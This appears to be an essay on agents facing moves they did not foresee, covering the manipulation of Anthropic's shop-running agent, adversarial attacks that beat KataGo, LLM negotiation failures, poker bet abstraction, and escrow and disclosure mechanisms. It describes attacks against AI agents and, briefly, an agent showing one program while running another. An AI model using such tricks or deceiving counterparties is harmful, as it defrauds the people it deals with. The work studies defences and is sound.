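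Claudius knew it could refuse, and it presumably knew that giving goods away brings in no money. But if it believed the fake rule, giving them away may have seemed the only permitted option. Unawareness therefore explains the loss only if Claudius did not consider that the rule might be fake. An analyst would need to see its reasoning from that moment to find out.

The shop also shows a gap in the theory of discovery. Schipper's discovery processes end because the game is finite, but the customers invented new tricks whenever an old one stopped working. The list of tricks may be finite, but Anthropic's staff did not exhaust it in many months of testing.

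Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that, despite the failures, the project grew into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. Such businesses can do well if most customers simply pay, so their growth is little evidence of how the agents would cope with a room full of determined reporters.

### Legal moves whose consequences a program got wrong

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and can capture groups that they surround. The rules define every legal move, so a Go program cannot be unaware of a move in the way the seller is unaware of reversals. However, an opponent can still play a move the program did not predict.

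In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attackers could query KataGo's neural network to see how it would respond, but during a game they could only place stones or pass.

The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

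A second attacker, trained against the patched version, lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97 per cent of games even when KataGo searched far enough ahead to be much stronger than the best humans. For most of each game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and often that estimate fell only one move before it lost the ring. The attackers otherwise played poorly and lost to human amateurs.

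In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions trained in this way. They also trained a version of their own through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each version, including the results from Wang and colleagues:

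| Version of KataGo | New attack | KataGo's search steps per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no training against rings | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, some training against rings | Ring variant | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more than twice as much | Ring variant | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more than twice as much | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, trained on both attacks above | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
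| Researchers' version after nine rounds | Elongated ring | 512 | 81% |

The defences worked well against the attacks they were built for. The researchers' final version lost only a few per cent of its games to attackers it had trained against. But training the new attacker in the last row took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the defender. Ring attacks also beat a strong Go program that Tseng and colleagues built on a different kind of neural network.

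These losses fit Halpern and Rêgo's wider sense of "unaware", which covers whatever a player cannot compute. More computation should therefore help, and it did somewhat. Wang and colleagues found that the ring attacker's win rate fell to 82 per cent when KataGo used a million search steps a move, and to 72 per cent with ten million, which takes over an hour a move even on high-end consumer hardware.

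The "gift" attack looks more like a case of KataGo mishandling information it had. KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids, yet it played as if the recapture were legal.

Whether the retrained programs discovered anything depends on how the analyst groups moves. If every ring attack counts as one move, KataGo encountered that move many times in training and still lost to it, which contradicts the assumption that a discovery lasts. The analyst could instead count each shape of ring as a separate move, so that every defeat comes from a move the program had not yet discovered, and there may be too many shapes to learn one at a time. People treat the shapes as one idea. One of Wang's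 co-authors, a Go expert, learned the attack from game records and used it to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and players can easily teach novices to defend against it.

Go is also a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so an equilibrium strategy would protect its user against any opponent. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and in theory an idealised version of this training leads to an equilibrium. The attacks show that KataGo is far from an equilibrium, although it plays better than any human. A designer therefore can't assume that a strong trained agent has the protection an equilibrium strategy would give.

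### Whether language models choose best responses

The solution concepts all assume that players choose best responses, but the coffee sellers that accepted losing offers often did not. Two studies from 2026 measured the same weakness in models that had the information they needed.

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had agents negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, such as price, delivery and warranty, and each side had private priorities. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked summary of what the other side wanted. The researchers scored each side's result from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (the best possible contract for that side). They ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement.

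The agents understood each other fairly well. By halfway through a negotiation, informed buyers identified the seller's priorities with an accuracy above 0.7, and informed sellers also improved, though more slowly. But the seller did not benefit from this knowledge. When only the seller had the summary, the seller's average score fell by 0.044 and the buyer's rose by 0.069. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, while the seller's loss is less than twice its own, so the evidence that the seller's knowledge helped the buyer is stronger than the evidence that it hurt the seller.

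The agents' written reasoning and offers show that sellers tended to move towards what they thought the buyer wanted without getting anything they valued in return. The final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how much either side cared about price. The researchers then made the agents name something to concede and something to demand before every offer. Deals did not become more efficient, and the share of negotiations between informed agents that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 20 per cent.

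In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested more directly whether models choose the best response. Three language models played repeated games with two actions against an opponent who chose between them with fixed odds. The researchers used each model's internal activity to estimate what information it had about those odds. In about 95 per cent of games, the best response to that estimate would have earned a higher payoff than the model's own play. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of the three, closed only 34 per cent of the gap between random and optimal play.

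The models failed to make a simple calculation. In one of the games, action B scores 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on what the opponent does, and action A scores 4.2 or 4.4, so B is always better. Part of the problem was a bias towards the letter A. The models often gave the best action a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower probability when it was labelled B.

The internal estimates show what information was available to the model, which may differ from what it used. But Sobotka and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked the models to state their estimates in words. The main experiments also required models to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out their reasoning. With GPT-5.4 mini, a more advanced model, the gap mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

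Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, and agents running on Claude traded the books for them. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners' tastes. After a short chat, an agent's ranking of two books matched its owner's 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Harsanyi's methods can handle this kind of missing information. But the goal was for everybody to get a book they would enjoy, so the result is weaker evidence of how agents do against someone who profits from their mistakes.

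When an agent does not reliably choose best responses, we cannot tell from its losses alone how much it is aware of. Suppose every buyer in the trade reverses whenever possible, and sellers ship on invoice 30 per cent of the time. Sellers then average 0.7 × $6 − 0.3 × $20 = −$1.80 per sale. This might be because 30 per cent of them have never thought of reversals, or because they all know about reversals but ship by mistake in 30 per cent of sales. A warning about reversals would raise the average to $6 in the first case and leave it at −$1.80 in the second.

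An analyst can still use the theory for agents that make such mistakes by keeping the modeller's game and the subjective games but replacing the best responses with measured choice frequencies. This makes the predictions more accurate for the situations measured, but it gives up much of the theory's purpose, since an analyst can work out best responses even for a game that no agent has played yet.

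### Testing with moves the developers did not choose

GNOME is a simulator for games such as Monopoly. It keeps the people who build an agent separate from the people who change the game, so the builders cannot prepare for particular changes. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes how the US defence research agency DARPA uses GNOME to evaluate agents from outside teams. The agents must respond as soon as a change appears, without stopping to retrain.

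In ordinary Monopoly, a player has to own every property of one colour before building on any of them. Boardwalk and Park Place are the two blue properties. If the simulator turns only Boardwalk lime green, it becomes its own group, and its owner can build there without owning Park Place. An agent that understands the rules should then value Boardwalk more than before. If both properties turn lime green, they still form one group, and the agent should play as usual. Testing both versions shows whether an agent responds to how a change affects the game or only to the change in appearance.

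Other changes have less obvious effects. Extra dice make a player less likely to land on neighbouring properties in consecutive turns, which lowers the income from owning a colour group. Railways, which are spread around the board, remain a good investment. GNOME supports hundreds of such changes, alone or in combination.

These changes happen to the game itself and affect every player. A payment reversal belongs to one side, and the seller sees it only after it has lost money. GNOME is therefore a better test of how an agent adapts to a discovery than of how it deals with an opponent who is hiding something. To test for that in the trade, a separate team could give the buyers a new move without telling the seller's developers, and then compare four versions of the same sale:

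| Version of the sale | Seller that was unaware | Seller that knows but mishandles | Seller that fears any warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments are final, no warning | Ships | Ships | Ships |
| Every buyer reverses, no warning | Ships | Often ships | Ships |
| Every buyer reverses, and the seller is told so | Uses escrow | Often ships | Uses escrow |
| The seller is told that buyers elsewhere reverse, but payments here are final | Ships | Ships | Uses escrow |

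Without the last version, a seller that switches to escrow whenever it reads the word "reverse" would seem to understand the danger. The comparison does not distinguish a seller that was unaware of the danger from one that underestimated its odds, since the warning corrects both. The seller's written reasoning in the second version may help distinguish them.

The separate team also needs a source of moves. Huang and colleagues used Wikipedia articles. Wang and colleagues trained an attacker, which found a weakness in KataGo that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited in the three years since its release, despite its many users. Training an attacker requires a copy of the agent to practise against and a clear measure of success, such as the money the buyer makes. The newsroom trial suggests that changing the human testers also helps.

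Tests should use new attackers, trained after the developers have finished their defences. The nine-round version of KataGo would have looked safe if tested only against its earlier attackers. A company that tests its seller only on tricks that have already worked would be similarly misled.

Detecting rare failures also takes many trials. If a seller fails in 0.5 per cent of negotiations, as GPT-5 did, 100 test negotiations have a 61 per cent chance of showing no failure. Testers would need about 600 negotiations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, or about 1,500 if the failure rate were 0.2 per cent. Once a tactic has succeeded, testers should repeat it many times and record how often it works.

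## Limiting the loss without listing the opponent's moves

Outside attackers can find moves that an agent's developers missed, but no amount of testing shows that the list is complete. Designers can still protect an agent in several ways. The agent can work out a new response when an unfamiliar move appears, or the designers can leave the counterparty less room to do harm. They can also pay people to reveal what they know, or build agents that care about one another's welfare. The table compares these approaches with an awareness-based model, which consists of a modeller's game and the subjective games of the players:

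| Approach | What the designer must know in advance | What it guarantees | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness-based model | Every move, and which moves each player is aware of | A prediction if everyone chooses best responses, but no limit on losses | Writing and solving a game for each view |
| Re-solving during play | The rules that define the legal moves | Nothing strict for a move outside the model, though measured losses in poker are low | Computing time at each unfamiliar move |
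| Narrowing the counterparty's options | Everything the agent can give away | A maximum loss | Profit from deals that would have gone well |
| Paying for disclosure | Who might know more, and how to enforce payments | The best outcome given all that the participants know between them | Rewards for disclosure |
| Agents that care about others | Whether the other agents care too | Better joint results in some games | Exposure to selfish agents |

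### Poker bets outside the program's model

Poker programs face a mild version of the problem. In no-limit Texas hold'em, players can bet almost any number of chips up to all they have left, and the two-player game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Programs therefore solve a smaller game, called an *abstraction*, that allows only a few bet sizes. They then need a way to respond when an opponent bets an amount the abstraction doesn't include.

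The older method was to round the bet to a nearby size. Suppose the nearest sizes in the abstraction are A and B, measured as fractions of the pot, and the opponent bets x, which lies between them. Under the *pseudo-harmonic mapping*, the program treats the bet as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

and as B otherwise. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, gives the example of a bet of 100 chips into a pot of 500, so that x is 0.2. If the nearest sizes are 0 and 0.25, f(x) is (0.05 × 1)/(0.25 × 1.2), or 1/6. One time in six, the program responds as if the opponent had bet nothing.

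Ganzfried and two others created Claudico, a program that used this formula against four top professionals in 2015. The professionals won by 732,713 chips over 80,000 hands. In one hand, Claudico rounded a raise down and then followed a strategy meant for a player who had put in about 7,000 chips, although it had put in nearly 10,000 of its 20,000. It folded. Calling would have been worthwhile with a 25 per cent chance of winning, and Claudico had about a 33 per cent chance against the opponent's actual cards.

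In another hand, a raise was slightly smaller than the smallest raise in the abstraction. The formula gave a 3 per cent chance that Claudico would treat it as a call. Claudico did, and later folded a good hand after committing three quarters of its chips. Ganzfried calls this the "off-tree problem". A better formula would not remove it, because any model small enough to solve leaves gaps between its bet sizes.

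Claudico's other two creators replaced rounding with a fresh calculation. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, describe *nested subgame solving*, which works as follows:

1. Before the match, the program solves the abstraction. The solution, called the *blueprint*, is a rough strategy for the whole game.
2. When the opponent makes a bet outside the abstraction, the program builds a new tree for the rest of the hand, starting from that exact bet.
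3. For each set of cards the opponent might hold, the new tree lets the opponent take a fixed payoff instead of playing on. This payoff is an estimate of what the opponent could have expected with those cards under the blueprint.
4. The program solves the new tree, follows the solution and adds it to the blueprint. It repeats the process if another unfamiliar bet appears.

The fixed payoff is needed because, when cards are hidden, the best reply to a bet depends on what the opponent could have gained by doing something else. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a coin that only player 1 sees. Player 1 can sell the coin, which brings $0.50 if it landed heads and costs $0.50 if it landed tails, or make player 2 guess how it landed, winning $1 if the guess is wrong and losing $1 if it is right. Player 2 should guess heads 25 per cent of the time. If the two sale payoffs were swapped, player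 2 should guess heads 75 per cent of the time, although the guessing game would be the same.

Brown and Sandholm compared the methods in a smaller poker game in which one player could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot and the other player's model lacked the 0.75 bet. They measured *exploitability*, which is how much worse a strategy does against its most damaging opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. They measured it in thousandths of a big blind, a forced bet that sets the scale of the game. Rounding had an exploitability of 1,465 per hand, while the versions of re-solving had between 119 and 150. In January 2017 their program Libratus, which used re-solving from the third betting round onwards, beat four top professionals by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 120,000 hands.

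Another program, DeepStack, used a similar technique. Other research concerns which bets to model. *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (2024) describes an earlier method by Brown and Sandholm that adds actions to the abstraction while the solver is running and converges to an equilibrium of the full game, even if the game is infinite. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) cites later work, including solving the game only to a limited depth, a superhuman program for multiplayer poker, and reinforcement learning to choose the bets.

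All these methods rely on the rules of poker. Even if a bet of 101 chips is missing from the program's model, the program can use the rules to check that the bet is legal and work out what could follow. It can also still fold. When a buyer reverses a payment, the unaware seller has no rules from which to build a new game tree, and it has nothing left to decide about that sale because the goods are already gone.

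The estimate of the opponent's payoff would also be wrong in the trade. Re-solving can guarantee that the program is no easier to exploit than with the blueprint, but Brown and Sandholm relax this guarantee for bets outside the abstraction, because they estimate the fixed payoff from a model without the new bet. They find that this works well in poker, where a few good bet sizes are enough for an accurate estimate. In the trade, the estimate from a model without reversals would be $10 for the buyer's gain after a shipment, when the actual gain is $40.

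In two-player poker, as in Go, an equilibrium strategy protects its user against any opponent. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, point out that this protection does not extend to settings that are not purely competitive, such as road traffic. They built planners for an agent that must find a route among others, with up to 50 agents in total. The agent does not know the others' strategies, so it revises its beliefs and plan as it watches them move, but it does know which moves each of them can make.

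A program might instead learn the rules from experience, and *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) cites work on looking ahead with a learned model. But a model learned from a company's past sales would include reversals only if a buyer had already made one.

### Leaving the counterparty less room

Designers who can't list a buyer's moves can often list what their own agent is able to hand over, and they can use that knowledge to set up escrow. Escrow secures $6 on each order, whatever the buyer had planned to do about payment, but the company gives up $4 whenever the buyer would have paid an invoice. The protection depends on the escrow provider's reliability, so the company should choose the provider itself in case a buyer suggests a fake one.

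A limit on unpaid goods can be cheaper. Suppose the agent may ship only one item at a time on invoice, and must wait until the buyer can no longer reverse the payment before it ships the next. The most it can lose is one item, worth $4. An honest buyer still buys five items, which brings the seller $10. If q is the chance that the buyer takes the first item, reverses and leaves, the seller expects

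10(1 − q) − 4q = 10 − 14q

This beats escrow when q is below 4/14, or about 29 per cent, whereas shipping everything at once beats it only when q is below 13 per cent. The drawback is delay, since the fifth item leaves the warehouse 480 days after the first if buyers can reverse payments for 120 days.

A company that runs many copies of an agent also needs an overall limit. If 1,000 copies each ship an order on the same morning, $20,000 of goods is at risk. If the company allows only 100 unsettled invoices at a time and uses escrow for all other orders, it can lose at most $2,000, even if every invoice buyer uses the same trick.

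Designers can restrict messages as well as money. Agents from different companies increasingly communicate through standards such as Agent2Agent, which Google announced in 2025. These standards cover how agents find each other and exchange messages, but not whether a negotiation makes sense. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) proposes rules for the content too. In its bargaining format, each message must be an offer, an acceptance or a rejection, with fixed fields such as the turn number and the proposed shares.

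A checking program sits between the agents and returns any message that breaks a rule to its sender. If an offer is valid but looks like a mistake, such as one worse for the sender than its previous offer, the program forwards it with a note. A format like this would have no field for the invented treaty that one buyer cited in the coffee-bean experiment, so the seller would see only the low price.

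To test the format, Albayaydh and Zhao had two agents divide 100 units of each of two goods. Each agent valued one good at 2 a unit and the other at 1, and they had opposite tastes. Giving each agent the good it preferred would produce a total value of 400, while splitting both goods equally would produce 300, or 75 per cent of the maximum. The researchers ran 30 negotiations for each row of the table:

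| Model | Messages | Negotiations that reached a deal | Average value of deals, as a share of the maximum | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Free text | 90% | 75.3% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format | 100% | 75.8% | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 78.2% | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Free text | 93% | 76.1% | 9.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format | 100% | 83.5% | 6.6 |
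| Llama 4 Scout | Fixed format with checks | 100% | 82.8% | 5.8 |

After reading the transcripts, Albayaydh and Zhao estimated that the 90 per cent figure should be closer to 97 per cent, because their software had missed some agreements. The format therefore made little difference to how often agents reached a deal. The smaller model's deals were barely better than an equal split, though the checks did make results more consistent. Neither agent was trying to cheat, so the experiment does not show how well the format protects against tricks.

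A companion experiment used a sealed-bid auction whose rules make it best for every bidder to bid its true value. The item always went to the bidder who valued it most. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was truthful in all 30 auctions, but Llama 3.1 8B's was truthful in only one. A designer therefore can't assume an agent will behave as the rules encourage, and may need to repeat the tests after changing the model. The researchers also asked three agents to divide five tasks among themselves, and only one of 24 attempts succeeded. They suspect the task was too hard for the model and their setup was partly at fault.

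A message format has no effect on what a counterparty does elsewhere. The buyer in the trade reverses the payment through a bank, so typed offers would not prevent the loss. A strict format can also block helpful moves that the designers did not foresee. An honest buyer who wanted to warn the seller about disputed charges would have nowhere to write the warning. In Halpern and Rêgo's opening example, an interface that left out B's better move would limit both players to a payoff of 1, when they could have had 2 and 3.

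### Paying people to reveal what they know

A counterparty or a rival may know about a possibility that the designers missed and have good reason not to mention it. Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, design rules that reward people for raising such possibilities. In one of their examples, a builder says that digging near a railway station may or may not uncover an unexploded bomb from the Second World War. The statement rules nothing out, so it contains no information in the usual sense, but it can alert a client who had never thought of bombs and so could not have asked about them.

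In an ordinary second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose bidder 1 values an object at 2. Bidder 2 values it at 1, but would value it at 3 if she knew about something only bidder 1 has noticed. If bidder 1 says nothing, he wins, pays 1 and gains 1. If he tells her, she outbids him and he gains nothing. So he stays silent, and the object goes to the person who would value it less if both knew everything.

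Pram and Schipper's auction for buying a complex project collects this kind of knowledge before it sets a price. Their example has two firms and three cost items, a, b and c. Firm 2's cost for item a is an invented figure here:

1. Each firm reports the items it is aware of and what each would cost it. Firm 1 reports 23 for a and 41 for b, a total of 64. Firm 2 reports 38 for b and 29 for c, a total of 67.
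2. A mediator combines the lists and tells both firms that the project involves a, b and c.
3. Each firm adds its costs for the items it had missed, without changing its earlier figures. Firm 1 adds 16 for c, which brings its total to 80. Firm 2 adds 25 for a, which brings its total to 92.
4. When neither firm has anything to add, the firm with the lowest total wins the project. The client pays it the second-lowest total, so firm 1 receives 92 and makes a profit of 12.
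5. If one firm was the first to report the complete list, the client also pays that firm a reward, even if it did not win. Here neither firm knew the complete list at first, so the client pays no reward.

With a single round of bids, firm 1 would have won with its bid of 64 and received 67. It would then have discovered item c and either lost 13 or asked the client for more money.

The reward covers the largest profit that a firm could have made by pretending to know less. Pram and Schipper prove that honest and complete reporting is each firm's best choice at every stage, as far as it can foresee, whatever the other firms do. The project then goes to the firm that can do it most cheaply, given everything the participants collectively know. No firm loses money by taking part. The client does not need to know any of the cost items beforehand, whereas an awareness-based model would require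 an analyst to know them all.

The proof relies on several conditions:

- Once a firm knows which items are involved, its costs do not depend on what other firms know about theirs.
- Gains and losses are in money, so a payment can make up for any lost advantage.
- The client can commit to choosing the cheapest firm before it knows what will be on the list. Pram and Schipper suggest that a court could check this afterwards.
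- A firm knows what a new item will cost as soon as it hears about it. They leave costly investigation to later work.

The client cannot know in advance how large the reward will be, and firms might mention irrelevant possibilities to increase it. Pram and Schipper offer a modified version that ignores such possibilities. In their more general mechanism, which is not limited to procurement, the other participants pay for the reward. This can leave someone with a loss. In one example, a participant receives an object worth 2 but pays 3 in total. People who suspect that others know more than they do may therefore refuse to take part.

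In the trade, keeping quiet about reversals is worth $22 to a dishonest buyer, and hearing about them in time is worth $26 to the seller. A reward between those amounts for reporting reversals would leave both better off, although a seller that paid $22 to save a single order would still lose $16.

The reward makes more sense for a company with 1,000 copies of the agent that share what they learn. One payment of $22 could prevent losses that would leave the company $26,000 worse off than if it had used escrow. A buyer who planned to cheat all 1,000 copies would want at least $22,000 to give up the plan, but an honest buyer who knew about reversals might accept much less. The company would have to make the offer before the copies shipped, and pay in a way that nobody could abuse. It still wouldn't learn about moves that nobody it asked had thought of.

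### Agents that care about others' welfare

Written rules always leave gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's reward function to a contract, since both specify what an agent gets for what it does. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 may not cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. They argue that reward functions have similar gaps, partly because designers cannot think of everything. They propose building AI systems that can draw on law and culture, which help fill the gaps in contracts between people.

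Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, study how much such gaps cost. In their model, a contract divides the possible states of the world into groups and applies the same rules throughout each group. If two states in a group call for different actions, no single rule is right for both. Let W*(ω) be the highest total payoff possible in state ω, and let W(M, ω) be the highest total that self-interested agents can reach in equilibrium under a set of rules M. The expected loss is

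Δ(M) = E[W*(ω) − W(M, ω)]

They prove that no set of rules the contract language allows can reduce this loss below a certain minimum, which is above zero.

The result depends on the strong assumption that, whatever rules the designer chooses, there is some chance of a state in which no equilibrium gives the highest total. A positive average loss then follows almost immediately, because the loss is never negative and is sometimes positive. Huang, Tharas and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails if contracts can distinguish every relevant state, or if the designer can make unlimited payments for the right outcome. Pram and Schipper's auction avoids the problem by letting participants add distinctions before anyone applies the rules. The theorem is therefore most relevant when nobody can add or verify the missing distinctions.

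Huang, Tharas and colleagues propose agents that maximise u + λW, where u is the agent's own payoff, W is the total payoff and λ is the weight the agent gives the total. In a social dilemma, where cooperation always raises the total, the best joint outcome becomes an equilibrium once λ is high enough.

They tested five language models in several games, including a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent also chose how much effort to make. Contracts could depend on whether an agent cooperated but not on its effort. The table gives the average scores for total welfare, out of 100:

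| Contract | Agents told to maximise their own payoff | Agents with neither instruction | Agents told to maximise the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9 | 99.5 |
| Agreed in words but not enforced | 10 | 89 | 100 |
| Enforced by computer code | 39 | 87 | 99.9 |

Under the enforced contract, the selfish agents usually cooperated but put in less effort, which the contract did not cover. In a version of the game without the effort choice, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts was only 16 points and could have been due to chance.

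The middle column is more informative about ordinary agents, because agents instructed to maximise total welfare unsurprisingly score well on it. Agents given neither instruction scored 9 without a contract but 89 after agreeing to one that nobody enforced. For these models, then, an agreement achieved much of what, according to the theorem, rules cannot achieve for selfish players. In simpler games without contracts, however, the researchers estimated that λ was close to zero for four of the five models.

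In a fishing simulation, the agents also wrote poor rules. They often set catch limits far below what the lake could sustain and renegotiated in only 12 per cent of the rounds in which an enforced contract was clearly inefficient. Even with enforcement, selfish agents tried to exceed the limit in 28 per cent of rounds.

The buyer in the trade would reverse its payment however much it cared about the total. The two gains add up to $20 whether or not the buyer pays, so it values paying at 10 + 20λ and reversing at 40 + 20λ. If the bank also charged the seller $15 for each dispute, reversing would be worth 40 + 5λ, and the buyer would pay if λ were above 2. Without such a fee, the buyer would pay only if it cared about something else, such as keeping its word. Huang, Tharas and colleagues recognise that maximising the total can be unfair, and they chose games in which the outcome with the highest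 total was also fair.

A seller that cared about the total gain could be safe by accident. With escrow, six items trade instead of five, so the total gain is $24 instead of $20. A seller unaware of reversals would therefore choose escrow if its λ were above 1.

Prosocial agents are also vulnerable to selfish ones. Huang, Tharas and colleagues warn that one selfish agent can be enough to make cooperation collapse, and may gain at the others' expense. They suggest that agents could inspect one another's source code for signs of prosociality before cooperating. This check would be useful only if the counterparty had to run the code it showed, because a dishonest buyer in the trade would have a reason to show the seller one program and run another.
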